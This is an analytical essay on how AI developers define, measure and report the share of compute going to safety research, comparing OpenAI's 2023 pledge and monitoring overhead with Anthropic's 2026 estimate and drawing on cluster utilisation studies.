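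Recent proposals define the boundary of safety research differently. In a hypothetical company disclosure by Dean and Larsen, classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent of all compute, and research that doesn't advance capabilities takes another 4 percent. Adding the two together would double the safety share. In their second example, where the company has moved most of its compute away from capabilities research, each takes 11 percent. AI Futures Project, by contrast, says that some safety research agendas, such as better monitoring, need compute "at runtime". By that reading, a company could count at least some of its monitoring towards a minimum for safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies could report their compute as AI research, safety research and inference for customers. Those categories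 leave no obvious place for a misuse classifier, which runs on customers' conversations but doesn't answer them.

Dean and Larsen's research category also includes work unrelated to safety. They describe it in one place as safety research, but they define it as research with minimal effects on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield list "narrow product development", alongside narrow safety work, as a possible exclusion from capabilities activities. Experiments to make a chatbot's voice sound warmer, for example, may not advance capabilities much, but they aren't safety research.

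Safeguards can reasonably count toward a safety total, because research protects people only if it is applied, and a company that cut monitoring to run more experiments could become more dangerous. But a company that promises compute for research is promising to use it to find things out. One way to distinguish research from safeguards is to ask whether the company would keep a job running if it expected to learn nothing more from it. At that point, it would end a trial of a new monitor but keep running a monitor it relies on.

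### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

The monitoring overhead of about 20 percent that OpenAI reported in August 2026 belongs with safeguards in operation. The figure is an average, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The 2023 pledge was also for 20 percent, but the two figures have almost nothing else in common.

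| | 2023 pledge | 2026 monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of figure | A promise | An estimate of a cost |
| Purpose | Research on aligning superintelligence | Watching models that OpenAI is training, testing or using |
| Base | Compute secured by July 2023 | Inference compute being monitored |
| Duration | Four years | As long as the monitored work runs |

The compute for monitoring is calculated as a percentage of only the inference in a monitored run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer then adjusts it based on how well it did. Only the attempts are inference, so if a run uses 60 units of compute for attempts and 40 for adjustments, monitoring at 20 percent adds 12 units, which is 20 percent of the 60.

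Monitoring at that rate can't reach 20 percent of a company's total compute, because the total includes the monitoring. If OpenAI used its entire fleet for inference and for monitoring that inference, every 100 units of inference would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units, or 16.7 percent. The real share must be lower, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way.

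The compute used for monitoring also rises and falls with the amount of work being monitored. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, and a paused run needs no monitoring, so the company could have been more cautious in those weeks while using less safety compute. Better engineering can also reduce monitoring compute without reducing safety. If OpenAI found a way to monitor just as well with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10 percent. That improvement would move a company further from a safety compute target, which is a good reason to leave monitoring out of a research target.

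Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't bill customers for the overhead. The company could therefore fairly say that it bears a cost for safety, as long as it didn't describe the monitoring as research.

### One run with two aims

Human-feedback training and safety tasks in a final run use the same compute for both safety and capability. Suppose a post-training run takes 100 units of compute. Of its tasks, 70 percent teach the model to write software, and 30 percent teach it to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest about what it has done. Without the safety tasks, the developer would still have needed 85 units, because some of those tasks also teach the model to follow instructions, which it would have had to learn another way. The developer has 1,000 units of research compute in total and uses 50 of them for other safety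 research.

| Rule | Safety compute from the run | All safety compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the whole run | 100 | 150 | 15.0% |
| Count none of it | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Count a proportion | 30 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Count the extra compute that safety required | 15 | 65 | 6.5% |

Counting the whole run as safety research gives an upper limit. But the same rule could also count all 100 units as capabilities research, so the accounts would show 200 units for a run that used 100.

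Counting none of the compute for work that advances both safety and capabilities gives a lower limit. Dean and Larsen's test does this by classifying any job that affects capabilities as capabilities work. That suits their aim of setting a cap that companies can't evade, but it is too strict as a measure of safety research. It could also do some damage, because a safety team that had to meet a target under this rule would avoid any method that also improved the product, even if it was the best method available.

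When only some of a run's tasks are safety tasks, the developer can count a share of its compute as safety research, based on either the number of tasks or the amount of text the model reads and writes. Text is the better measure because the compute a model uses depends mainly on how much it reads and writes. Tasks vary widely in length. A refusal may be a few sentences long, while an attempt at a programming task can be many thousands of words. If safety tasks are 30 percent of the tasks but only 10 percent of the text, a run that uses 100 units of compute contributes 10 units when measured by text, instead of 30.

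The extra compute comes closest to the amount the developer used because of safety. Calculating it means estimating how much compute a run without the safety tasks would have needed, because the developer never did that run. Engineers can compare small runs with and without the tasks, but the difference may not be the same at full scale. The rule also favours the product by assigning it all the shared compute. Suppose the safety tasks would have taken 40 units on their own. Then adding the programming tasks to them required 60 more units, adding the safety tasks to the programming tasks required 15, and the other 25 served both aims. Dividing those 25 equally would give safety 27.5 units, close to the 30 it gets from its share of the tasks.

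For a run whose main purpose is a product, the extra compute is the most defensible figure, and a proportion based on text is a workable substitute if the developer can't estimate it. The developer might have included the safety tasks anyway, because customers dislike a chatbot that lies, but that doesn't change how much compute the tasks took. Readers need to know which rule a company uses, since in this example the choice alone moves the share from 5 to 15 percent.

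### When safety research advances capabilities

Safety research can have spillover, meaning that it makes models more capable even if nobody intended it to. For example, researchers who study why a model ignores its instructions may find a way to make it follow them, and the product then sells better. Spillover differs from a joint cost because the job had only one aim, and the benefit to capabilities may appear later, in another team's work.

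AI Futures Project includes spillover from safety research to capabilities in a model of its proposed rules. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so capabilities research would in effect have 10 percent of the compute instead of 5. Although this spillover is assumed rather than measured, the example shows how much it can matter when safety gets most of the research compute.

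The full 25 percent should count as safety research, rather than the 20 percent left after subtracting the spillover. A share of compute is supposed to show what the compute was used for, and the researchers used all of this compute for safety research. The gain in capabilities was a by-product that took nothing away from that research. Subtracting spillover would also penalise the most relevant research, since work on the company's best models is the most likely to improve them. And nobody can make the subtraction until the effects are known, which may take years.

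The case for a discount is that many people who use the share hope safety research will keep up with capabilities research, and spillover makes that harder. In the group's example, safety has five times as much compute as capabilities research before spillover is counted, but only two and a half times as much afterwards. Giving a company full credit for all its safety research also encourages it to choose the projects with the largest commercial benefits. Over several years, it could meet its target honestly yet end up with a research programme that mostly improves its products.

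Cameron D. (2026) argues in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that some problems have so many parts and plausible lines of attack (a "high-surface-area") that an outsider can find something the specialists have missed. The argument is a response to safety researchers who doubt that their ideas spill over much into capabilities work, because people who work on capabilities have already thought harder about the same questions. The post is about discussing ideas in public and offers no measurements. Its argument is stronger inside a company, where capabilities researchers can read the safety team's results and use its code.

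AI Futures Project would account for spillover into capabilities by adjusting the minimum share of compute a company must devote to safety, rather than by subtracting from the company's safety total. It would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities, and raise it towards 25 percent if the research turned out to help safety without helping capabilities too much. Alternatively, it suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using the findings in its frontier models, and that regulators adjust the minimum accordingly. Leaving the total alone seems right, because it then stays a matter of record and people can argue about the effects separately.

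The publication rule has a drawback here too. It stops a company from keeping capability gains to itself, and auditors would have to check that the company published them. Competitors could then use those gains, so the industry might advance faster than if the company had kept them secret.

### Reaching a target by widening the category

Choices about which workloads count as safety research matter more when a company can change them after making a promise. In 2023, OpenAI pledged compute for superintelligence alignment, and a year later it said the compute was for "safety efforts". The example of a hypothetical developer with 1,000 units of compute shows how large such a change can be.

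| Work added to the count | Units added | Share of all compute so far |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence alignment | 20 | 2% |
| Alignment and interpretability of current models | 30 | 5% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 20 | 7% |
| Safety training of products | 30 | 10% |
| Monitoring and filters | 60 | 16% |
| Security, protections for teenagers and work against influence operations | 40 | 20% |

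The developer raises its reported share from 2 to 20 percent by counting more workloads as safety research, without reallocating any compute. Each addition is defensible by itself. OpenAI, for example, calls its protections for teenagers safety work, and most people would agree, so the developer can reach the target without misusing the word "safety".

A broader definition of safety research could also include work on societal resilience. If a company's automated AI research becomes too risky, IFP, an American think tank, wants the company to shift resources to other work. The company could use them to spread existing AI more widely or for research that makes the automation safer, "either by improving model safety directly or by boosting societal resilience". Resilience could include vaccine research or repairing old software. Such work may do a great deal of good, but a company that counted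 it as safety research could use very little compute to study its own models.

A wide category can be reasonable. Failing to align superintelligence is a small part of what can go wrong with AI, and protecting teenagers from harm today is useful too. If a company had promised 20 percent for all of this work from the start, it could fairly count all of it. The problem is promising compute under a narrow category and reporting it under a wider one. A simple check is to measure how much compute the wider category was already using on the day of the promise. If the invented developer was then using 200 of its 1,000 units for this work, its promise of 20 percent, read in the wider sense, never required it to do anything new.

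## From chips allocated to computation performed

Once a company has decided which work counts as safety research, it can measure either the chips it assigns to that work or the computation those chips perform. The two measures can give very different shares of the company's total. A team that holds a tenth of a company's chips may do less than 2 percent of its computation, even if every figure in the budget is correct.

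Compute goes through five steps between a promise and a result, and a team can lose some of it at each one.

| Step | What the team has | How it can lose compute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual plan | A share of the chips the company expects to run | Chips arrive late, or managers cut the share at the next review |
| Team quota | Permission to use a certain number of chips | Managers assign old chips or refuse requests for more |
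| Job queue | An experiment waiting to start | Other teams' jobs go first, or too few suitable chips are free at once |
| Running job | Chips working on the experiment | A more urgent job interrupts it, hardware fails, or the chips wait for data |
| Useful work | Results | Inefficient code wastes time, or a bug makes the results worthless |

Every research team at a large company loses some of its allocated compute to budget reviews, queues and broken hardware. These losses lower safety research's share of the compute used only if the safety team loses proportionally more than the other teams do.

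### How companies share out chips

OpenAI reviews budgets every quarter, so a team that plans a year of experiments in January could lose chips several times before December. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the company had been short of compute for many years and every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much they get. He said its "most intense internal conversations" were about how to divide it. A safety team's share therefore depends partly on how well its leaders argue, and the Superalignment team reportedly kept losing those arguments.

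The simplest kind of quota reserves chips for one team, so they stand idle whenever that team has nothing to run. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster of 219 chips, split into twelve parts with fixed monthly quotas. Over one week the chips averaged 19.8 percent utilisation, even though jobs were waiting because their groups had reached their limits. Researchers submitted work in bursts during the day and used up their quotas, leaving the chips idle until the next burst.

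A company can reduce this waste by letting teams borrow each other's idle chips. Runway, which makes AI video models, gives each team a reserved quota but lets jobs from a shared queue run on any chips that are idle. When a team wants its chips back, the system interrupts the jobs running on them. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) reports that this raised utilisation by more than 20 percentage points. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) reports that Runway also lends researchers some of the chips that serve its customers, starting when demand falls in the evening and ending before the morning peak.

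Borrowing makes a team's share harder to state because the chips it is allocated can differ from the chips it uses. If a safety team has a quota of 100 chips, uses 60 and lends out 40, it has 100 by allocation and 60 by use. Another safety team might have a quota of 20 and borrow 80 more every night. It would have 20 by allocation and 100 by nightly use, but it could lose the borrowed chips at any moment.

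*GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 10,365 chips at the Chinese technology company Alibaba in October 2024. Low-priority jobs ran on spare chips, and the cluster evicted about half of these jobs on average. The eviction rate ranged from about 2 percent at quiet times to 94 percent at the worst late-morning peak. About two-thirds of the evictions happened when high-priority jobs claimed their reserved chips. An evicted job loses everything it has done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, so it can occupy chips for hours and produce nothing.

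Google's scheduler interrupts medium-sized jobs more than large or very small ones. It avoids evicting the largest jobs because restarting them takes a lot of resources, and very small jobs usually finish before anything displaces them (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*). A safety team that mostly ran medium-sized experiments would therefore lose more time than the people training the main model, even if nobody had decided that safety mattered less. At Google the loss would be small, because jobs of every size had all the chips they needed more than 95 percent of the time.

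### From chips to arithmetic

The amount of computation a team gets from its quota is a product of five terms:

**computation performed = chips × peak performance per chip × hours available × fraction of hours occupied × fraction of peak achieved**

Available hours exclude time before a chip is installed or while it is under repair. A chip is occupied when it is assigned to a job, even if the job is idle. The last term is the speed of the job's arithmetic as a fraction of the chip's maximum speed.

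Because the terms multiply, several ordinary losses combine into a large one. If chips are available 95 percent of the time, occupied for 80 percent of that time and running at 35 percent of peak, they perform 27 percent of the computation they could in theory.

Wongpanich and colleagues use a similar chain for Google's chips, but they exclude work done since a job's last checkpoint if the job then fails or is interrupted. The formula above includes that work because the chips performed it. Google's measure is therefore closer to useful work, but both measures count experiments that run without failure and produce no new knowledge.

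Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and gives 100 of them to its safety team. The team's chips are all Nvidia A100s, and the other 900 are H100s, the model that came after the A100. At 16-bit precision, an A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second and an H100 can do 989 trillion. The safety team's chips run jobs half the time, and the other chips run jobs 90 percent of the time.

| Measure | Safety team | Everyone else | Team's share |
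|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Peak performance (trillion operations a second) | 31,200 | 890,100 | 3.4% |
| The same, counting only occupied hours | 15,600 | 801,090 | 1.9% |
| The same, if the team reaches 20 percent of peak and the others 35 percent | 3,120 | 280,382 | 1.1% |

If both groups reach the same fraction of peak, the team performs 1.9 percent of the computation. The age of its chips accounts for more of the gap than the idle time does. The team would have performed 5.8 percent with H100s that were busy half the time, compared with 3.4 percent with A100s that were as busy as everyone else's chips.

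A safety team can end up with older chips even if the company isn't hostile to safety. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so old chips stay in its fleet for years after better ones arrive, and some team has to use them. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had the oldest chips.

Peak arithmetic speed can exaggerate the disadvantage, though. A chip's memory speed often limits text generation more than its arithmetic speed does, and the faster A100s have about 60 percent of an H100's memory speed. The 3.4 percent therefore understates the value of 100 A100s to a team that mostly runs models rather than training them. The disadvantage is greater for a team that wants to train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which A100s don't support.

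The fraction of peak also depends on the type of work. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and 1 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text. They also expect experiments to use chips less fully than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug code and start jobs that fail. Like most other research teams, a safety team would therefore usually perform less computation per dollar than the team training the next product.

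### What researchers have measured

Frontier developers don't publish their cluster logs. The best evidence comes from other organisations that have analysed theirs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) covers six months of jobs on 4,704 A100s at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was building language models in 2023. The chips were in two clusters, Seren and Kalos, and neither served customers.

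In Kalos, 92.9 percent of jobs evaluated models but took only 0.8 percent of the chip time. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) found a similar split by job size on 800 H100s in Japan, where a single project was adapting language models for medicine.

| Jobs | Share of all jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Kalos, evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Kalos, pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
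| SAKURAONE, one machine of 8 chips | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| SAKURAONE, 17 or more machines | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Nine-tenths of the Shanghai laboratory's jobs tested models, but those jobs used less than a hundredth of its compute. The second figure is the right one for a share of compute. It doesn't measure safety work, since many of the jobs were ordinary tests of skills such as programming. The share may be higher at a laboratory today, because an evaluation in which an AI agent works on a task for hours uses far more compute than one that asks for a short answer.

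The evaluation jobs were small and short, but they waited longest because the laboratory had reserved most of its chips for pre-training. Once started, the jobs also used their chips inefficiently. In one test of a model's programming, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5 percent of the time. The chip then sat idle for another 19 percent while ordinary processors checked whether the model's programs worked. Hu and colleagues rearranged these steps so that a batch of evaluations finished up to 1.8 times as fast.

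Small jobs in Japan also had low utilisation. The median was about 20 percent for jobs on one or two machines, compared with 98.4 percent for jobs on 17 to 32 machines. Konishi and colleagues think many of the small jobs were evaluations or data preparation, which depend more on ordinary processors and storage. A safety team that mostly runs evaluations could therefore have low utilisation even if it is well organised and has plenty to do.

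A high reading can also mislead. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, point out that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool can report an A100 as 100 percent busy when only one of its 108 processing units is working. The two Shanghai clusters had median readings of 97 and 99 percent, but the median activity of their processing units was about 40 percent. The Japanese cluster reached 36 to 41 percent of its 8-bit peak in a standard training test. Entering 99 percent as the last term of the formula would overstate the computation by more than half.

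#### Idle chips and long queues

A team can have jobs waiting to run even when its chips are underused. Sheinberg and colleagues found that Princeton University's 319 A100s averaged 29 percent utilisation over ten days in autumn 2024. Yet half the jobs that needed one chip waited almost two hours or longer, and half of those that needed several waited at least two days. Each job reserved whole chips, and half of the single-chip jobs averaged under 5 percent of their chip's processing capacity. Jobs that never used their chips took up only 2.8 percent of the reserved time, so most of the waste came from jobs that did some work.

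Chemists and engineers reserved most of the time at Princeton, and computer scientists reserved less than 5 percent, so utilisation there is weak evidence of utilisation at a company that trains language models. But queues and idle chips also occur together in industry. In the Alibaba cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, tasks needing eight chips had a median wait of 4.8 hours, although jobs held only 63 to 85 percent of the chips, depending on the chip model.

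Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined a newer and much larger set of Alibaba records. The fleet they studied grew from about 111,000 to 155,000 chips in half a year. In 52.7 percent of the job records, the system had placed the job on a machine with enough chips, but the job never became ready to run. Training jobs became ready 92 percent of the time, compared with only 42 percent for offline inference jobs. In offline inference, a model processes a batch of inputs with no user waiting, as in many evaluations. These are percentages of records, not chip-hours, so they don't show how much compute Alibaba wasted.

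Zhang and Liao also calculate that jobs requested only 43.4 percent of the available chip-hours, but that figure may be much too low. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), which uses the same data, could match execution records to scheduling delays for only 58.8 percent of the chip-hours, and coverage jumps about 108 days into the 185-day period. If Zhang and Liao's records have the same gap, jobs requested closer to three-quarters of the available chip-hours. An auditor could similarly underestimate a safety team's share of compute by dividing the chip-hours in the team's incomplete log by those available across the whole fleet.

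Some of the remaining chips were free but hard to use. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang and Liao cite, gives several reasons, including that the idle chips were scattered across machines or lacked enough ordinary processors to go with them. A safety team that needs 64 connected chips can do little with 64 free chips in different buildings.

#### Failed and cancelled jobs

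About 40 percent of the jobs in the Shanghai clusters failed, but they used only about a tenth of the chip time because most failed early. In Japan, 16.9 percent of jobs failed, and they used 0.3 percent of the chip time. Cancelled jobs used far more, over 60 percent of the chip time in Shanghai and 73.5 percent in Japan.

Much of that time was useful. Researchers often set a training run to last longer than they expect to need, then stop it when the model has learned enough or clearly won't. But in Shanghai some jobs stalled without an error message and held their chips until someone noticed. Completed jobs used only 20 to 30 percent of the chip time there, so a company that counted only those jobs would leave out most of its research.

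### What an unused quota means

Suppose a safety team has a quota of 1,000 chips and uses 300. Its company may have broken its promise in practice, for example by giving the team's jobs such low priority that they rarely finish. Or the team may be small and have few experiments ready. Both happen, and the 30% usage rate alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

The second explanation is more plausible for a new team than critics usually acknowledge. Twenty percent of OpenAI's July 2023 fleet would have been roughly 400 H100-equivalents for each member of the Superalignment team. One researcher can keep 400 chips busy by training models, but only after someone has designed the experiment and written code that runs across all of them. The team had requests for compute refused, which suggests that it could have used more than it got, though not necessarily the full 20 percent.

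The argument for counting use is that chips a team can't use produce no research. A manager could grant a generous quota on chips that urgent jobs always occupy, or on a cluster where the team has no access to the latest models. The company would still have met its commitment if allocation were the measure. Counting use would reveal that the quota went unused, because the team's logs would not contain those hours.

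But a team with a usage target has a reason to waste compute. It could repeat experiments whose results it already knows, or leave a training run going long after the model has stopped improving. Becoming more efficient would also make the target harder to meet. If a safety team made its evaluations 1.8 times as fast, as the Shanghai laboratory did, and ran nothing extra on the same chips, its recorded chip-hours would fall by 44 percent. An outsider might then accuse the company of cutting safety research when the team had done just as much.

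Idle chips can also be useful. Google deliberately leaves some machines underused so urgent jobs can start quickly. A safety team might want a similar reserve so it could investigate a new model's strange behaviour within hours instead of waiting in a queue.

The compute a team used is the better measure of what the team did. The compute allocated to it is the better measure of what the company offered, provided the team could get the chips when it asked. A promise to "dedicate" compute is mainly about the offer, so it would be unfair to call the promise broken because researchers took a month to plan an experiment. It would also be unfair to call it kept just because an allocation was recorded in a spreadsheet, since that doesn't show the chips were available to the team.

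### Which records would settle it

The logs that a cluster already keeps would separate many of these cases.

| What happened | Queue | Chips | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team had few experiments ready | Short waits | Idle or lent out, and quickly returned on request | Few requests for more |
| The quota existed only on paper | Long waits or frequent evictions below the quota | Busy with other teams' jobs | Low priority for the team's jobs |
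| Managers held the team back | Long waits at the quota limit | Fully occupied | Refused requests for more |
| The code was inefficient | Could be short or long | Occupied, with little activity | Faster runs after engineers improve the code |
| The team was padding its hours | Could be short or long | Occupied and active | Repeated jobs whose results nobody uses |

Alibaba's public records show that a company can collect much of this on a very large fleet. According to *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, the records list allocated and used chip-hours separately, along with each job's type, priority and chip type, and the average activity of the processing units. They also show when each job was submitted, started and ended. An auditor could use these records to work out how long a team waited and how much of its allocation it used, and could use the chip type to convert hours into peak performance.

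The purpose of the computation is harder to recover. *OmniPilot* (2026) drew on a scheduler's records of 500,000 jobs, which included utilisation and how each job ended but not which model it ran. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs as using vLLM, a common program for running language models, or a similar program. They didn't read the job scripts, because that would have invaded users' privacy. Without project labels, an auditor couldn't use such a log to tell a test for deception from a test of arithmetic.

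A scheduler also doesn't record requests for compute that a manager refused in conversation. Evidence of refusals like those reported at OpenAI would be in emails, forms or meeting notes. For each request, an auditor would want the date, the number and type of chips, the answer and the reason for it. Comparing answers across teams would show whether safety researchers were refused more often than others or whether every team was short of compute.

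Researchers may not request all the compute they could use. At Princeton, 95 percent of jobs were for a single chip, and Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that long waits for larger groups of chips discouraged people from asking for more. Safety researchers who expect a refusal may likewise plan only experiments that fit the chips they have. They would then make few requests and have a short queue, just as they would if they had all the compute they wanted. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to ask them what they would have run with more.

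## Shares that have been reported and whether they can be compared

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety between 13 and 20 July. This figure describes compute already used, whereas OpenAI's 20 percent was a promise.

Anthropic published its figure along with measurements of how much of its AI research AI systems do themselves and how well it oversees its AI agents. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's reason for including compute, that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic described the numbers as a snapshot and expected them to change if developers did coordinate.

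### How Anthropic counted

Anthropic's 6 percent estimate excludes work that advanced both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that its safety classifiers use, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company called the estimate conservative because of these exclusions. The estimate roughly covers the research that Anthropic did for safety alone. The article doesn't list the projects that qualified, so the 6 percent may or may not include a test for hacking skills, for example.

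Leaving out joint work could lower a developer's reported share a lot. In the earlier example of one post-training run with two aims, the invented developer's share ranged from 5 to 15 percent, depending on how the run was counted. Anthropic's rule, which leaves out joint work, gives 5 percent in that example.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes the labels behind the estimate as best-effort, which suggests that some were missing or wrong. Suppose the labels covered 80 of every 100 units of research compute, and 6 of those 80 were safety. A company calculates a safety share of 6 percent if it treats the unlabelled work as non-safety research, and 7.5 percent if it assumes that work had the same mix as the rest.

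A company with a reputation for caution has a reason to report a high share. Anthropic chose exclusions that lowered its share, which counts in its favour, but it still did the labelling itself. It plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics like this one.

Outsiders with good access may still be unable to publish what they find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A detailed list of how much compute each project got might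 well count as such information. In November, Gan was still relying on the July week.

Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a compute share is a poor guide to the company's overall safety effort. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute spending ($0.6 billion) and 20 percent of the staff spending ($0.4 billion), it gets $1 billion of the $12 billion total, or 8.3 percent.

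Gan cites a 2024 article in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 6 percent isn't directly comparable with that target, because budgets include salaries and ethical use is a broader category than the one Anthropic counted. But in this example, including salaries couldn't raise the share to a third. Even if every researcher worked on safety, safety would get only $2.6 billion of the $12 billion, or 22 percent.

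Press accounts report a figure of 12 percent for the same week but disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute used for AI-driven research, while IT之家 describes it as the share of AI-driven research compute used for safety. The figure is best left out of comparisons until someone establishes which is right.

### One pool of compute

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, is little help in finding a yearly figure. Gan quotes two passages that explain why. The company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between building models, serving customers and its own needs, and it plans and assesses this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

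When safety research shares chips with other work, only records of individual jobs can show how much compute it used, because the same chip may test a model for deception in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. If safety researchers had their own chips, a developer could calculate the chip-hours available to them in a year by multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the year.

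Anthropic must have some of those records. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns workloads to chips across several cloud companies and four makes of chip. Such software has to track where each job runs, but it can place jobs well without a record of which ones are safety research.

The filing is consistent with the September estimate, since a company can manage its compute as a whole and still label one week of it. But it suggests that the labelling was a special exercise. If so, Anthropic would have to work out the purpose of most of the year's jobs from project names and old logs.

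An annual share calculated from weekly shares would also have to weight each week by its compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half. Gan gives $5.56 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. Measured by spending, a week in the third quarter therefore counts almost three times as much towards the year as a week in the first. If safety had taken 10 percent in the first quarter and 4 percent in the third, its share across both quarters would be 5.5 percent, not the unweighted average of 7 percent.

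### From research compute to the whole fleet

Anthropic's base was research compute. To get safety's share of everything the company runs, a reader has to multiply:

**share of all compute = share of research compute × (research compute ÷ all compute)**

Gan calculates from the filing's financial statements that at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. If the rest went to research, research took at least 62 percent in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. Safety's 6 percent share of research compute would then be at least 3.7 percent of the total in 2025 and at least 4.4 percent in the first half of 2026.

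That result depends on several assumptions, and they don't all err in the same direction.

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong | Effect on the 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except paying customers is research | Free users, other internal uses and idle chips also take compute | Too high |
| Paying customers took the full 27 or 38 percent | Both figures are upper limits | Too low |
| A dollar buys the same compute for every use | Chips and contracts differ in price | Could be either |
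| July had the same split as the earlier periods | The limit for paying customers had been falling | Probably too low |
| Safety means research for safety alone | Joint work and classifiers also serve safety | Too low, as a measure of all safety compute |

The first assumption is probably the worst. If free users took 10 percent of the spending and idle chips took 7 percent, the idle share in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, research would be 56 percent of the total instead of 73, and safety would be 3.4 percent. Safety would fall below 3 percent only if research were less than half of the spending. A reasonable guess for safety's share that week is therefore 3 to 4.5 percent, using Anthropic's strict definition of "safety".

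Counting the classifiers could change the answer more than all of these. They are part of the whole fleet's compute but not of the research base. If they used 4 percent of the fleet's compute, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, safety research and classifiers together would have used about 8 percent.

Gan's economic model shows how easy it is to confuse the two bases. It starts with 5 percent of all compute going to safety, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers. Gan labels these shares as assumed and cites Anthropic's 6 percent beside them. But Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, and on that basis the model's safety share is 9 percent, one and a half times what Anthropic reported.

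### Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 1 to 2 percent

The table sets Anthropic's estimate beside the figures from OpenAI.

| Figure | Numerator | Base | Period | Allocated or used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Research for safety alone | Research compute | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Used | Company estimate, reported by IT之家 |
| Anthropic, about 4% | The same | All compute, measured by spending | The July week, combined with accounts for 2025 and early 2026 | Safety compute used, total paid for | Calculated from Gan's limits |
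| OpenAI, 1 to 2% | One team's compute | Total not specified | Not specified; the team existed from July 2023 to May 2024 | Not specified | Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker |
| OpenAI, 20% | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Promised | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI, roughly 20% | Safety monitoring | Inference being monitored | August 2026 | Used | OpenAI |

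Anthropic also monitors its agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002 percent of them. But Anthropic's 6 percent figure is for research, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figure for monitoring.

Outsiders such as Epoch AI can estimate how many chips Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each have. They can't tell from chip sales or satellite images how those chips are used, so a figure for the share devoted to safety has to come from the company or someone inside it. Counting published safety papers is a poor substitute, because an experiment that uses little compute can produce several papers, while one that uses a lot may never be published.

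The easiest step in comparing Anthropic's 6 percent with the Superalignment team's 1 to 2 percent is putting them on the same base. If the team's figure was a share of all OpenAI's compute, and research used about three-quarters of that compute, the team had 1.3 to 2.7 percent of research compute.

That is still well below 6 percent, but it covers one team of about 25 people, while Anthropic's figure covers a whole company. OpenAI had other people working on safety at the time, and it hasn't published how much compute they used. If they used 4 percent of its compute on research that Anthropic would have counted, safety's share of OpenAI's research compute was about 7 to 8 percent, which is higher than Anthropic's. If they used half a percent, the share was 2 to 3.3 percent, which is lower.

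Comparing individual teams doesn't help either. If the Anthropic group most like OpenAI's Superalignment team used a quarter of Anthropic's safety compute, it would have had 1.5 percent of the company's research compute, which is within the range for Superalignment.

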